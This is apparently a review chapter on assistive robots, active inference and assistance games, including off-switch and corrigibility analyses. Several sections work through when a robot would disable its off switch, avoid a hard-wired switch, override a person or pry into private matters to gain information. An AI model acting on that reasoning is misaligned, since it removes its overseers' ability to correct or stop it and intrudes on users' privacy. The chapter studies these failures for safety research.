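Suppose the robot boils the water while the person gets out either a teapot or a cafetière. The person slightly prefers tea but hasn't thought about it yet. The robot happens to reach for the coffee, the person follows by picking up the cafetière, and both become more confident that they are making coffee. In the simulation, too, the first choice of colour was random, and the pair then kept to it as they adjusted to each other. Under the model, making coffee would still count as a success.

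A confident robot would be worse. Maisto and colleagues had the leader assign zero probability to the goals it had ruled out, and Bayes' rule can never raise a probability from zero. This works well when the leader is right. But if a robot had been equally certain that the goal was coffee, reaching for the teapot would never have changed its belief, and the person would have had to adapt. An assistance game avoids this symmetry between person and robot by scoring both by the person's objective. Maisto and colleagues restrict their model to cooperative tasks and describe competitive and mixed ones as a challenge for later work.

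### A robot arm that asks before it moves

In *Active Inference for Interaction-Mediated Control of a High-Dimensional Robotic Arm*, Paterson, Stein and colleagues (2026) tested the first kind of tie, in which one module infers the preferences and another acts on them. Their simulated arm has three to six links and moves in a plane, driven by motors at its joints. Four round objects stand in a two-by-two grid. The user wants the arm to touch two of them at once, with any part of its length, but doesn't tell it which two.

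Four objects make six possible pairs. A program called the interaction broker starts with a probability of 1/6 for each pair, and a separate controller moves the arm. They work in short cycles:

1. The broker sends the controller the current probability that the user wants each object. The controller samples 32 or 64 short movements at random and predicts where each would leave the arm.
2. The broker calculates how much it would expect to learn from showing each of these movements to the user, and picks the one with the highest information gain.
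3. The user sees the preview and answers yes or no. The arm doesn't move.
4. The broker updates its belief about the six pairs by Bayes' rule and sends the controller new probabilities for the four objects.
5. The controller samples a fresh set of movements, chooses the best one under those probabilities, carries out only its first step, and the cycle begins again.

In an invented example, a preview ends near both objects on the left. The user says yes with probability 0.9 if they want the left pair, 0.1 if they want the right pair, and 0.5 if they want one object from each side. The expected information gain is 0.123 nats. After a yes, the left pair has a probability of 0.30, the right pair 0.03, and each of the four mixed pairs 0.17. Each object belongs to three of the six pairs, so it started with a probability of 0.5. The yes raises this to 0.63 for each object on the left and lowers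 it to 0.37 for each object on the right.

The controller uses these numbers as weights in its preference distribution:

ln C = −(1/2σ²) Σ_k p_k (1 − φ_k)² + constant

Here p_k is the probability that the user wants object k, φ_k rises smoothly from near 0 to 1 as the arm gets close enough to touch object k, and σ sets how sharp the preference is. The formula gives the average log-preference over the six pairs, so it follows the more cautious of the two rules in the biscuit example.

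Sending one number per object loses the broker's information about which objects go together. If the broker has narrowed the options to the left pair or the right pair, with even odds, every object has a weight of 0.5, just as at the start. Touching both objects on the left then scores the same as touching one on each side, although only the first could be what the user wants.

The answers have a different role here from the taps on the hearing-aid wearer's watch. The broker uses each yes or no as evidence about the pair and has no preference for hearing yes, so it gains nothing by choosing previews that are easy to approve. In the simulations, the user answered no between 43% and 47% of the time. An agent trying to avoid negative appraisals would have had a reason to lower that figure, even if that meant learning less.

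Most of this system is ordinary Bayesian inference. The broker computes its belief exactly rather than by minimising free energy. Paterson and colleagues switched off the controller's own information gain, so it chose movements by pragmatic value alone. That leaves all the information-seeking to the broker, which has no goals of its own. The system also never has to decide whether a question is worth asking, because it asks one before every movement and asking carries no penalty.

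#### What the arm achieved

Paterson and colleagues ran 576 episodes in which the controller received the user's true preferences and another 576 in which it received the broker's probabilities. An episode succeeded if the arm touched both wanted objects at once at any moment before time ran out. The arm succeeded in 97.9% of episodes with the true preferences and in 73.4% with the inferred ones.

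| Links in the arm | Success, true preferences | Success, inferred preferences | Broker's best guess correct | Final entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 100% | 67% | 29.2% | 1.611 |
| 4 | 100% | 77% | 47.2% | 1.428 |
| 5 | 97% | 72% | 25.0% | 1.678 |
| 6 | 95% | 78% | 16.7% | 1.695 |

Entropy measures the broker's remaining uncertainty at the end of an episode. It is ln 6, or 1.792 nats, if six pairs are equally likely, and zero if the broker is certain.

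The row for six links is the odd one. The arm succeeded in 78% of episodes, its highest rate with inferred preferences, although the broker's best guess was correct in only 16.7% of them, the one-in-six rate expected by chance. The broker had removed about 0.10 nats of uncertainty on average, roughly 5% of the total. A lack of time to ask questions doesn't explain this, since half of the successful episodes needed at least 52 questions.

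With four links, the broker did learn something, and its best guess was right almost half the time, but the success rate was about the same. The comparison between arms is rough because each length had its own controller settings, but success clearly didn't depend closely on identifying the right pair.

#### Why the success rate says little about inference

Paterson and colleagues did not penalise the arm for touching objects the user didn't want. At the start, every object has a weight of 0.5, so the controller's best movement brings the arm close to all four. If the broker learned nothing, the controller would keep that goal throughout. A long arm lying across the grid could easily touch the two wanted objects and one or both of the others, and the episode would still count as a success.

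The experiment doesn't show how much the inference helped, because no condition kept the weights at 0.5 for the whole episode. The difference between 97.9% and 73.4% shows roughly how much the arm lost by not having the true preferences, but measuring how much it gained from the broker would require its success rate without any inference. If uniform weights had produced 40%, the questions would have been very valuable, whereas at 73% they would have added almost nothing. Maisto and colleagues' version with uninformative positions is the kind of control this experiment lacks.

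A penalty for unwanted contact would make the test much harder and, for most real tasks, more realistic. Someone who asks a robot to clear two of the four cups off a table wants the other two left alone. Paterson and colleagues describe identifying the targets and completing the task as separate outcomes, and they acknowledge that their experiment can't separate the effects of uncertain preferences, the choice of questions and the control of the arm.

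The simulated user made the inference easier than it would be with a person. The program that generated the answers used the same formula as the broker's model of the user, so the broker only had to work out which pair the user wanted. If that formula had been wrong, the broker could have become confident in the wrong pair.

The formula is also a strange model of how a person would answer. It makes a yes more likely the better the preview is relative to all the other movements the controller has just sampled. A preview that takes the arm slightly away from both targets can therefore get a yes if most of the alternatives are worse. A person who saw only the preview couldn't make that comparison and would probably say no. The broker also counts the absence of a complaint as a yes rather than a missing answer, so a user who looked away would seem to approve of everything.

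### From simulated users to real ones

The arm experiment belongs to a University of Glasgow research programme on active inference in human-computer interaction. Murray-Smith and colleagues set out its theory in 2024, without implementations or results of their own. They describe several uses for an active-inference agent. Designers could use one as a stand-in for the user, to test an interface before anyone has to use it. They could also build the whole system as an active-inference agent, or put an agent between a real user and an existing system. Murray-Smith and colleagues call this last option transduction and expected it to be among the first to show results. In the arm experiment, the broker and controller together form such an agent between the user and the arm.

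Another arrangement, reflection, gives the system an active-inference model of its user. This would come closest to the drinks example. The broker doesn't use reflection, because its model of the user is just a formula for the probability that the user will say yes.

The group has started to build models of users that might serve this purpose. Klar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour*, simulated a person moving a cursor to a target and clicking on it. They gave the simulated user a perceptual delay of a tenth of a second and adjusted its settings by hand to match one real user's data. With the same settings for every target, the model reproduced that person's slower movements for small or distant targets, but the simulated user started moving sooner than the real one.

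Klar and colleagues gave their simulated user a preference for hitting the target and a separate preference for not clicking outside it. The second preference makes the agent wait until it is fairly sure that the cursor is in the right place. The arm's controller has no equivalent preference. Adding one for avoiding the unwanted objects would steer the arm away from them and make its success depend much more on what the broker had learned.

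None of these Glasgow studies tests an assistant with real users. Klar and colleagues compare a simulated user with a real one, without an assistant. Paterson and colleagues use an assistant with a simulated user, and say that experiments with people will be needed to show whether the design is practical.

Such experiments would have to change how the arm queries the person. In the successful episodes with six links, the median arm reached the targets after about 1.55 seconds of simulated movement and 52 queries, each with a preview of 0.12 seconds of motion. The simulation treats the answers as instantaneous, but a person who took one second over each would spend most of a minute judging tiny movements to produce a second and a half of motion. By contrast, Podusenko and colleagues required their agent to learn from as few appraisals as possible, because a wearer who has to keep rejecting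 new settings can't follow the conversation.

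## Defining the person's objective as the shared objective

Each method so far gives the robot its own preferences and then adds the person's preferences to them, through a weight, a message between modules or a preference for smiles. In an assistance game, the robot and the person share a single objective from the start, which is the person's. Only the person knows what it is, so the robot has to learn it as it acts.

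*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the game its standard form. The paper responded to problems with inverse reinforcement learning, an engineering relative of inverse planning in which a robot infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. A robot that adopted that reward function as its own would want the person's coffee for itself, like the robot that copied a preference for tea. The method also assumes that people act as though they were alone, so it doesn't allow for people acting to teach the robot.

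### The parts of the game

The formal definition is a list:

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩

A draw from P₀ sets the starting state s and the person's objective θ, one of the set Θ. The person sees θ and the robot doesn't. At each step both see the state, choose actions from their own sets (A^H for the human, A^R for the robot) and see what the other chose. Both then receive the same reward, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ), and T gives the probability of the next state. The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Most of this has a counterpart in the kitchen robot's model:

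| Assistance game | Active-inference model |
| --- | --- |
| θ, the person's objective | preference state z, under the rule that it never changes |
| S, states that both players see | s, which may be partly hidden |
| P₀, starting distribution | D |
| T, transitions | B |
| R, the shared reward | C, tied to z, with nothing else in it |
| the person's policy | the likelihood P(a ∣ z) |

The reward row is equivalent to an other-regarding weight of λ = 1. The robot's battery matters only if the person's objective depends on it. The game includes only one person, so the other resident's medicine counts only if the person asking for tea cares about it.

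In the active-inference model, the designer writes down how the person behaves, while in the game the person is a player who can change their behaviour because a robot is watching. This difference is bigger than the one shown in the last row. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show why the person might change their behaviour, using an example in which a robot helps someone make paperclips and staples. The person's θ is the value of a paperclip, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, in any mixture, and then the robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

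A person with θ = 0.52 who was working alone would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. If every θ was equally likely at the start, a robot that expects people to act as if alone learns only that θ is above 0.5, and it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes this to mean that they value the two about equally, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person's choice lowers the value of their own items by 0.04 and raises the value of the robot's by 3.2. The score has no term that rewards teaching or learning, so both arise only because they raise the total.

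The robot likewise asks a question when the answer would improve the drink enough to outweigh the drawbacks of asking. It doesn't sacrifice anything to gain information for its own sake, though whether an agent should do so is disputed.

### Solving it

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the best pair of policies needs to depend only on the current state and the robot's belief about θ. The two-player game therefore reduces to a partially observable Markov decision process for one imaginary coordinator. But each of the coordinator's actions must specify what the person would do under every possible θ, so the number of actions grows exponentially with the size of Θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes that exponential factor by using the fact that the person already knows everything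 relevant. It also drops the assumption that the person is perfectly rational.

In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied assistance games that the two players play repeatedly. With their fast algorithms, the average payoff approaches at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best joint policy in hindsight would have earned. They prove that guaranteeing a larger fraction is computationally intractable.

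### Why an uncertain robot lets itself be switched off

Someone who has given a robot the wrong goal will want to stop it, but a robot pursuing almost any goal does worse if it is stopped. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) reduced this problem to a single decision in *The Off-Switch Game*. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to allow it or press the off switch. The person knows the action's value to them, U, but the robot has only a belief about U.

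Suppose U is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 otherwise. Acting yields an expected 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If the robot waits, an accurate person allows the good action and stops the bad one, which yields an expected 0.6. The 0.4 gain from waiting is again the value of information, but here the person uses the information and the robot never needs to see it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting is never worse than the alternatives when the person chooses rationally, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. This result requires the person's choice to depend on U. If a faulty switch cut the power at random 40% of the time, waiting would yield only 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, and the robot would do better to disable the switch.

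### Where deference ends

| | Good with probability 0.6, accurate person | Good with probability 0.99, accurate person | Good with probability 0.99, person errs 5% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act at once | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Switch off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.94 |

In the last column the robot stops deferring. If the action is good with probability p and the person errs with probability e, waiting yields p − e and acting yields 2p − 1. Waiting is therefore better only if e is less than 1 − p, meaning the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot. For waiting to be better, the person's error rate must be below 40% at p = 0.6 and below 1% at p = 0.99.

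Sometimes a robot shouldn't defer to the person. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't give the child an off switch. They assume that people err mostly when little is at stake, and *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to other kinds of irrationality. The stakes also affect whether the robot should wait. If the bad outcome were worth −10 instead of −1, acting at p = 0.99 would yield 0.89 and waiting would still yield about 0.94, so the robot would wait.

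The robot needs an estimate of e to apply the rule, and a small error in that estimate can reverse its decision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) therefore treats both the person's tastes and the noise in their judgment as hidden from the assistant.

Keeping the robot artificially unsure makes it perform worse. A robot that ought to be 99% confident but is only 60% confident will wait every time for the person who errs 5% of the time, and earn 0.94 where it could have earned 0.98. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows faster when the robot has more actions to choose from.

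### Objections to relying on uncertainty

#### A wrong model of what people can want

The deference theorem assumes that the robot's uncertainty includes the truth. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, built small games that violate this assumption. In one, the robot can take an action worth 2 − 52θ to the person or a safe one worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In a tenth of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the robot compute 2 + 52θ instead. The faulty robot then takes the first action whatever it believes about θ. In half of these cases, or 5% of the total, θ is 1 and the person gets −50. This contributes −2.5 to the average, which the other cases cannot offset.

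Adding an off switch changes nothing if the robot treats the order to stop as evidence about θ, because its formula favours carrying on under either value. Hard-wiring the switch works better. The person can then order the safe action and follow it with a shutdown, which yields 1 from a sound robot and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But a faulty robot will avoid the place where the switch operates if it can. Carey also tried rewarding the robot for shutting down. If the reward was large, even sound robots shut down and did nothing useful. If it exactly matched the reward the robot expected from carrying on, the robot's behaviour depended on whether avoiding the switch happened to slightly lower or raise its reward.

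In the kitchen example, a sign error in the link between the robot's objective and the person's would make the robot work against what the person wants. A smaller error, such as leaving cocoa off the list of drinks the person might want, is enough to cause trouble, because the robot may treat every correction as a mistake by the person.

One reply, from Milli and colleagues, is to have the robot follow orders for a trial period, check whether its model predicts them, and defer permanently if it doesn't. Carey answers that a robot whose model confuses a good action with a bad one would pass this test, because it would predict "the action" correctly every time and then carry out the bad one. He wants a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is wrong, and he wants the robot to have no incentive to remove it. He thinks researchers could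 describe such a system within the assistance-game framework, but his paper doesn't supply one.

#### A robot that has learned all it can

A second objection is called the problem of fully updated deference, after an article on the website Arbital. The robot defers because the person knows something it doesn't. Once it has learned everything it can from the person, it no longer has that reason to defer, and it will act on whatever beliefs it then has.

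The trouble can start much earlier. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the switch is the robot's only source of information about U in their game. Suppose the robot could instead disable the switch, study the person by other means until it could tell good from bad 99% of the time, and then decide. Starting from p = 0.6, that plan yields 0.6 − 0.01 = 0.59, while deferring to a person who errs 5% of the time yields 0.55. The robot therefore disables the switch while still very unsure.

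Their treatment of the certain robot implies an answer to the general worry. If the robot knows what the person wants and expects the person to choose badly, it should prevent the mistake for the person's sake. I find this convincing only when the robot's model is right. Carey's faulty robot is just as confident and gives the same justification, so an outside observer can't tell the two apart by their confidence. The reply is therefore most convincing when people least need an off switch.

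#### A robot and a person who see different things

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) removes that assumption but keeps the person perfectly rational. In its example, an assistant has code that will delete files. The person knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows which version the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely.

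| Value of running the code | Legacy code | Modern code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| System 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the person's best rule is to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on 2.0, for an average of 1. The pair does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, which yields 7/4. The person can then infer from being asked that the code is modern. So the best assistant acts without asking half the time, even though the person never makes a mistake.

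Giving the person more information can make the assistant defer less often. In a variant with three system versions, the assistant always defers if the person sees only the first digit of the version number. If the person sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Letting the assistant send a short message can also make it defer less often. A best policy in which the assistant always defers is guaranteed to exist only when the assistant can report everything it has seen.

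Garber and colleagues argue that someone might object even when the person is better off each time, because the payoff in the model may leave out part of what the person cares about, such as being asked. They also note that their game has a single round and that asking carries no penalty. The lack of a penalty matters a great deal when the robot is confident. At p = 0.99, it gains only 0.01 by consulting even an accurate person, so a small penalty could outweigh the gain.

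#### Corrections that the robot can't understand

A robot can have the right set of objectives and still misread a correction. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with a person and a robot who take turns placing blocks. After two blocks, one of the two possible shapes needs a block at the side next. The other can take either a side block or a top block next. A robot that expects the person to plan as if alone gives a side block a probability of 1 under the first shape and ½ under the second. If b is its prior belief in the first shape, its belief after seeing a side block is at most

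2b / (1 + b)

From b = 0.25 this rises only to 0.4, so the robot completes the second shape. The person can't prevent this, wherever they place their block. Making the person more rational doesn't help, because the formula already assumes they plan perfectly.

The remedy is to have the robot assume that the person chooses blocks partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the second shape would have placed a top block, which would have identified that shape, so the robot infers from a side block that the person wants the first. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, for a restricted class of games, one round of this reasoning reaches the best joint solution. Others have warned that the method depends on people teaching in this way. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that such a robot responds more to what people do, even if its assumption about them is inaccurate.

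### Does an active-inference agent inherit the result?

The active-inference agent gets the same result if C depends on z in the way described earlier. With +1, 0 and −1 as log-preferences, the pragmatic values are again 0.2, 0 and 0.6. The agent doesn't need a planner that foresees its own beliefs, which it needed to see the benefit of asking about tea, because "wait for the person" is a fixed action and the person makes the choice.

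An approximation could still remove the robot's reason to wait. To save computation, a designer may have the agent hold separate beliefs about separate hidden states. If the robot predicts that the person will press the switch with probability 0.4 and, independently, that the action is good with probability 0.6, it loses the connection between the two. It then models the person like the faulty switch, so waiting scores 0.12, less than the 0.2 for acting, and the robot acts. The robot's own preferences can have a similar effect. If it prefers completing the action by k nats, waiting yields 0.6 + 0.6k and acting yields 0.2 + k, so it bypasses the person once k exceeds 1.

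The limit also applies here. At p = 0.99, with a person who errs 5% of the time, the person's decision provides only about 0.026 nats of information about whether the action is good. Adding this to the score for waiting gives 0.966, still less than the 0.98 for acting, even if the robot would learn nothing from acting. The agent also has the block-builder's problem, because the likelihood in the drinks example also models the person as choosing as if alone. None of the active-inference agents in the earlier sections has an off switch, so these conclusions come only from the formulas.

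### Assistants built on the shared objective

#### Combining words with actions

*Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning* (Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues, 2024) describes CLIPS, an assistant for requests such as "Can you pass me the red key?" when there are three red keys. CLIPS assumes that the person has a plan for both of them, carries out their own part and mentions some of the rest. For each possible goal, a planner works out the joint plan, and a language model estimates how likely someone with that plan would be to make the request. CLIPS uses Bayes' rule to combine this estimate with evidence from the person's movements, then picks the action with the lowest expected cost across the goals that remain.

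The joint plan includes the assistant's part, but the assistant should not treat its own actions as evidence about the person's goal. As Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain, it chose those actions itself, without knowing the goal. Suppose a robot starts with even odds that the person's goal requires its help, and that it would start moving 90% of the time if so and 10% of the time if not. If it has stood still for two steps and counts that as evidence, it will put the probability that the person needs help at about 1% and keep standing still. CLIPS therefore treats the assistant's actions as interventions, written do(a), which can change the world but do not change the belief about the goal. An active-inference agent needs the same precaution if its model contains a joint plan that links z to its own actions.

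In tests on 30 puzzles where a simulated person wants one of four gems behind locked doors, CLIPS gave the true goal an average probability of 0.74, compared with 0.55 from words alone and 0.31 from movements alone. People who judged the same scenes averaged 0.67, and CLIPS's goal inferences correlated with theirs at 0.93. The alternative assistants needed plans 1.26 to 1.68 times as long. In 25 household problems, CLIPS gave the true goal a probability of 0.63. However, CLIPS can't ask questions, because it uses the QMDP heuristic and plans as if its uncertainty were about to disappear.

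#### Building houses in Minecraft

Earlier assistance games had about ten possible objectives. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) presents a game with more than 10^400. A person builds a house in a version of the video game Minecraft, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. The person and the assistant both receive +1 for each correct block and −1 for each incorrect one.

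A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because its early guesses were mostly wrong and lost it points. Rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks helped a little, but Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this abandons the shared objective and could give the assistant an incentive to keep the person from building. AssistanceZero instead separates predicting from acting. A single neural network outputs a proposed action, an estimate of future reward, a prediction of the block at every location in the finished house, and a prediction of the person's next action. A search procedure uses these outputs to try out sequences of moves before the assistant makes one.

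Working with the best simulated person, AssistanceZero built 26% of the house and cut the person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant trained to imitate a human helper built 3% and saved about four actions. Real participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, the imitator's at 1.7 and an expert human helper's at 4.0. They were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. When someone broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed the others like them.

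Every likelihood in this field depends on a model of the person, and Laidlaw and colleagues also compared several such models with recordings of five people. One of the worst predictors was a reward-maximising builder with some randomness, which approximates the softmax rule. Its prediction error (cross-entropy) was 12.2, compared with 1.9 for a model that imitated the recordings. They chose a model that combined imitation with planning, which had an error of 2.0 and built at about the speed of real people. The objectives were easier than real ones because the researchers assigned the houses and the assistant knew exactly how a finished block would score.

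#### Deciding when to ask

CLIPS doesn't ask the user questions. REVOIR, an assistant described in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, including Zhi-Xuan, 2026), can do so when a request in ordinary language is ambiguous. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. REVOIR then simulates the answers to a possible question, works out how much better it could act after each, and subtracts the burden on the user of reading and replying. It asks only if the result is better than acting at once.

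On a benchmark of household tasks, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a system trained to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 percentage points better than always asking. When users could easily correct a finished answer, REVOIR often determined that a question would add nothing and answered immediately. General-purpose reasoning models adapted less well, and asked for less clarification as their reasoning effort was increased.

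The users in these tests were also language models, but REVOIR's internal model of the user differed from the simulator that answered it, which makes the test harder than the robot arm's. REVOIR also uses a language model to estimate how well an action would serve each possible intention. If that estimate is wrong in the same direction for every intention, the user's answers won't correct the error, as with Carey's faulty robot.

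## Whether the agent should value information for its own sake

The robot in an assistance game asks a question only if the answer could improve what it does for the person, while an active-inference robot also values the information itself. Both ask the first question about tea or coffee, but only the active-inference robot goes on to ask a second one whose answer couldn't improve what it does for the person.

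### Questions that can't improve the drink

Suppose the person has answered "tea", so the robot believes with probability 0.9 that they want tea, and it has time to ask one more question before the kettle boils. The person again answers correctly 90% of the time, independently of the first answer. They will say "tea" with probability 0.82, which raises the belief to 0.988, or "coffee" with probability 0.18, which lowers it to 0.5. The robot gains 0.146 nats of information on average.

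It doesn't gain a better drink. After a second "tea" it serves tea, and after "coffee" the two drinks are equally good, so it may as well serve tea then too. Serving at once has an expected loss of 0.1 × 3 = 0.30 nats. Asking first gives

0.82 × 0.0122 × 3 + 0.18 × 0.5 × 3 = 0.03 + 0.27 = 0.30

so the value of information is zero. The robot could also ask for the person's favourite colour. With two equally likely colours and the same accuracy, the answer carries 0.368 nats, as much as the first question about the drink, and has no bearing on what to serve.

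| Question | Information gain | Value of information |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First question about the drink | 0.368 | 1.2 |
| One more about the drink | 0.146 | 0 |
| Favourite colour | 0.368 | 0 |
| Up to two more about the drink, stopping if the first agrees | 0.213 | 0.216 |

The last row shows the opposite mistake. If there is time for two more questions, the second can break the tie when the first contradicts the original answer. The majority of three answers is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which cuts the expected loss from 0.30 to 0.084. A robot with no information term that looks only one question ahead calculates no benefit from the first of these questions, so it asks neither.

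### What the term is good for

The information term can make up for that robot's short-sightedness. Suppose each question carries a penalty of 0.1 nats. Without the term, the robot serves tea immediately, but with it the robot asks again, because the question would bring 0.146 nats, which is more than the penalty. If the person repeats "tea", a further question would bring only 0.021 nats, so the robot stops and serves. If the person says "coffee", it asks once more. A planner with full foresight would do the same, and the robot ends up 0.098 nats better off after penalties.

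Planning every round in advance takes a lot of computation. With ten possible questions, two answers to each and five rounds, a full planner has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, branches to consider, while a one-step planner with the information-value term compares ten numbers. This is a strong practical argument for using the term as an approximation to full planning.

Active-inference researchers also like measuring goals and curiosity in the same unit, because the agent then needs no separate rule for when to explore. But the agent still has to weigh information against preference, and nothing about the person makes one nat of information worth one nat of preference.

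A better argument is that the information may help with later tasks. The favourite colour is useless for making tea, but tomorrow the robot may have to choose a cup. If there is a 10% chance of such a choice, again with 3 nats at stake, the answer is worth 0.12 nats today. A planner whose model includes tomorrow would count this value without any bonus. The information term is 0.368 whether the chance is 10%, 90% or zero. It is therefore easiest to defend when the designer can't list the future tasks, as with a household robot that will stay for years, and hardest to defend when the robot has one job.

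### Needless questions and prying

The term can also make the drink worse. This can happen when the robot has time for two more questions, a belief of 0.9 and no penalty. If it looks one question ahead, it asks about the colour first, because that question scores 0.368 and the drink question scores 0.146. The one remaining question can't improve the drink, so the robot loses the 0.216 nats that two questions about the drink would have gained. If it looks two questions ahead, it asks about the drink first, and the person gets the best possible drink. But 82% of the time the person confirms "tea", and the robot then spends its second question on the colour, which is pointless.

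Prying is a more serious problem than chatter. The robot gains most from asking about what it knows least, which often includes things people have chosen not to tell it. Suppose the person is texting one of eight friends, whom the robot considers equally likely, and would truthfully say which if asked. The answer carries ln 8, or 2.08 nats, of information. The first question about the drink is worth 1.568 nats in total to a robot that foresees how it will use the answer. So if there is time for only one question, the robot asks who the person is texting and then guesses the drink.

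A designer could put a dislike of intrusive questions into C. The penalty would have to outweigh the information bonus for every intrusive question the robot might think of, and that bonus grows with the number of possible answers.

### Does the term follow from the theory?

Supporters of active inference have often presented curiosity as a consequence of minimising free energy, whereas other approaches add an exploration bonus by hand. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020) dispute this in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*. They extend variational free energy to future observations in what they consider the natural way, keeping its accuracy and complexity terms from perception. Complexity measures how much beliefs change, so expected information gain enters this extended free energy as a penalty. Since they have to subtract the information gain to get expected free energy, they conclude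 that the term is "present by construction".

They say that an agent using their extended score tries to explore as little as possible. The effect is milder in the tea example, where the robot is indifferent to information if it likes both answers equally. An informative question then has an inaccuracy of 0.325 and a complexity of 0.368, for a total of 0.693. A question answered at random has the same total, with an inaccuracy of 0.693 and a complexity of zero. The derivation therefore still gives the robot no reason to be curious.

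Millidge and colleagues don't object to using the term, but they propose a different score, the free energy of the expected future, which measures the divergence between what the agent predicts and what it desires. It contains the same information gain, and it turns into ordinary variational free energy once an observation has arrived, so one objective covers both perception and planning. But it has a second exploratory term that favours noisy observations. For the question about the drink, the goal part of the new score counts 0.368 against asking, and the information gain counts the same amount in its favour. They cancel, so the question scores zero, the same as a question answered at random. The new score was meant to justify the agent's curiosity better, but it doesn't reliably preserve it.

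*Reframing the Expected Free Energy* shows that the familiar formula with information gain and pragmatic value follows exactly if risk over observations plus ambiguity is the basic definition, but Champion and his co-authors know of no justification for that definition beyond its intuitive appeal. Their proofs linking it to the other formulations also restrict what the agent may prefer, because some mixture of states must be able to produce its preferences over observations. The robot's 3-nat preference for a smile over a frown breaks this rule. It would require a smile to have a probability of 0.95 under C, but this person smiles at most 90% of the time, so the strongest permitted preference is 2.2 nats.

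The other definition, risk over states plus ambiguity, can be justified because it follows from assuming that the agent will reach its preferred states. The formula with information gain can't be recovered from this definition. Under this definition, as with the poor camera at the fridge, asking about the drink only adds ambiguity (0.325 nats here), so the robot prefers to stay silent.

Defenders replied by changing the model instead of the score. Nuijten and van de Laar (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, add "epistemic priors" to the agent's generative model and show that minimising ordinary variational free energy then yields expected free energy plus a complexity term. *Active Inference is a Subtype of Variational Inference* (2025) explains that one of these priors encourages actions that resolve ambiguity, another favours informative states, and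 a third encourages observations informative about the model's parameters.

This answers the complaint that planning and perception need unrelated mathematics, but it doesn't show that an inferring agent must be curious, because someone has to add the priors. In *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?*, Nuijten, Lukashchuk and colleagues (2026) rewrite the priors as entropy terms added to the ordinary objective, and locate everything specific to active inference in those terms. Without those terms, the agent is still doing variational inference. The theory permits them, but the case for including them has to come from how agents with them behave.

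### How closely the term approximates good planning

Wei takes the information-gain term as given and asks how well an agent with it performs when judged by reward. He compares three planners that all update their beliefs as observations arrive. The ideal planner accounts for those future updates when it plans, while the naive one plans as if it would learn nothing more. The third plans like the naive one but adds information gain to its reward, as standard active inference does. The naive planner ignores the value of information, and according to Wei's main theorem, the added term makes up part of the resulting loss.

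The theorem compares upper limits on how far each planner can fall short of the ideal. The limit is lower with the bonus, but that doesn't guarantee better performance. The reduction can also be small. With 3 nats at stake and a discount factor of 0.9, the bonus removes only 1/27 (about 4%) of the part of the limit that depends on information.

The proof also needs strong assumptions. Preferences must be strong enough to keep the agent from being distracted by information, which largely assumes away the colour question. Every step must also provide at least 2 nats of information, which only a question with eight or more possible answers can do. Wei calls his assumptions conservative and notes that many practical problems are more benign. Still, the theorem doesn't cover the tea-or-coffee robot, and the prying question about the text message is one of the few in the kitchen example that would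 provide enough information.

Wei's analysis changes for planners that predict their own future beliefs, as in sophisticated inference. Such a planner already counts the value of information correctly, so an added information bonus can only pull the agent away from the reward-maximising choice. Wei suggests making preferences sharper, which reduces the relative weight of information. This works only if asking has some penalty in C. Multiplying every log-preference by ten raises a penalty of 0.1 to 1, which is enough to stop the agent from asking the colour question. If asking has no penalty, the colour question scores higher than serving the tea at once, however sharp the preferences are.

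Wei doesn't conclude that the bonus is a mistake. An agent can be optimal at earning reward or at gathering information, and active inference mixes the two aims. The mixture may be fine for a scientist's instrument, but an assistant that asks about the colour is using someone else's time to gather information for its own sake.

### People who pay for information

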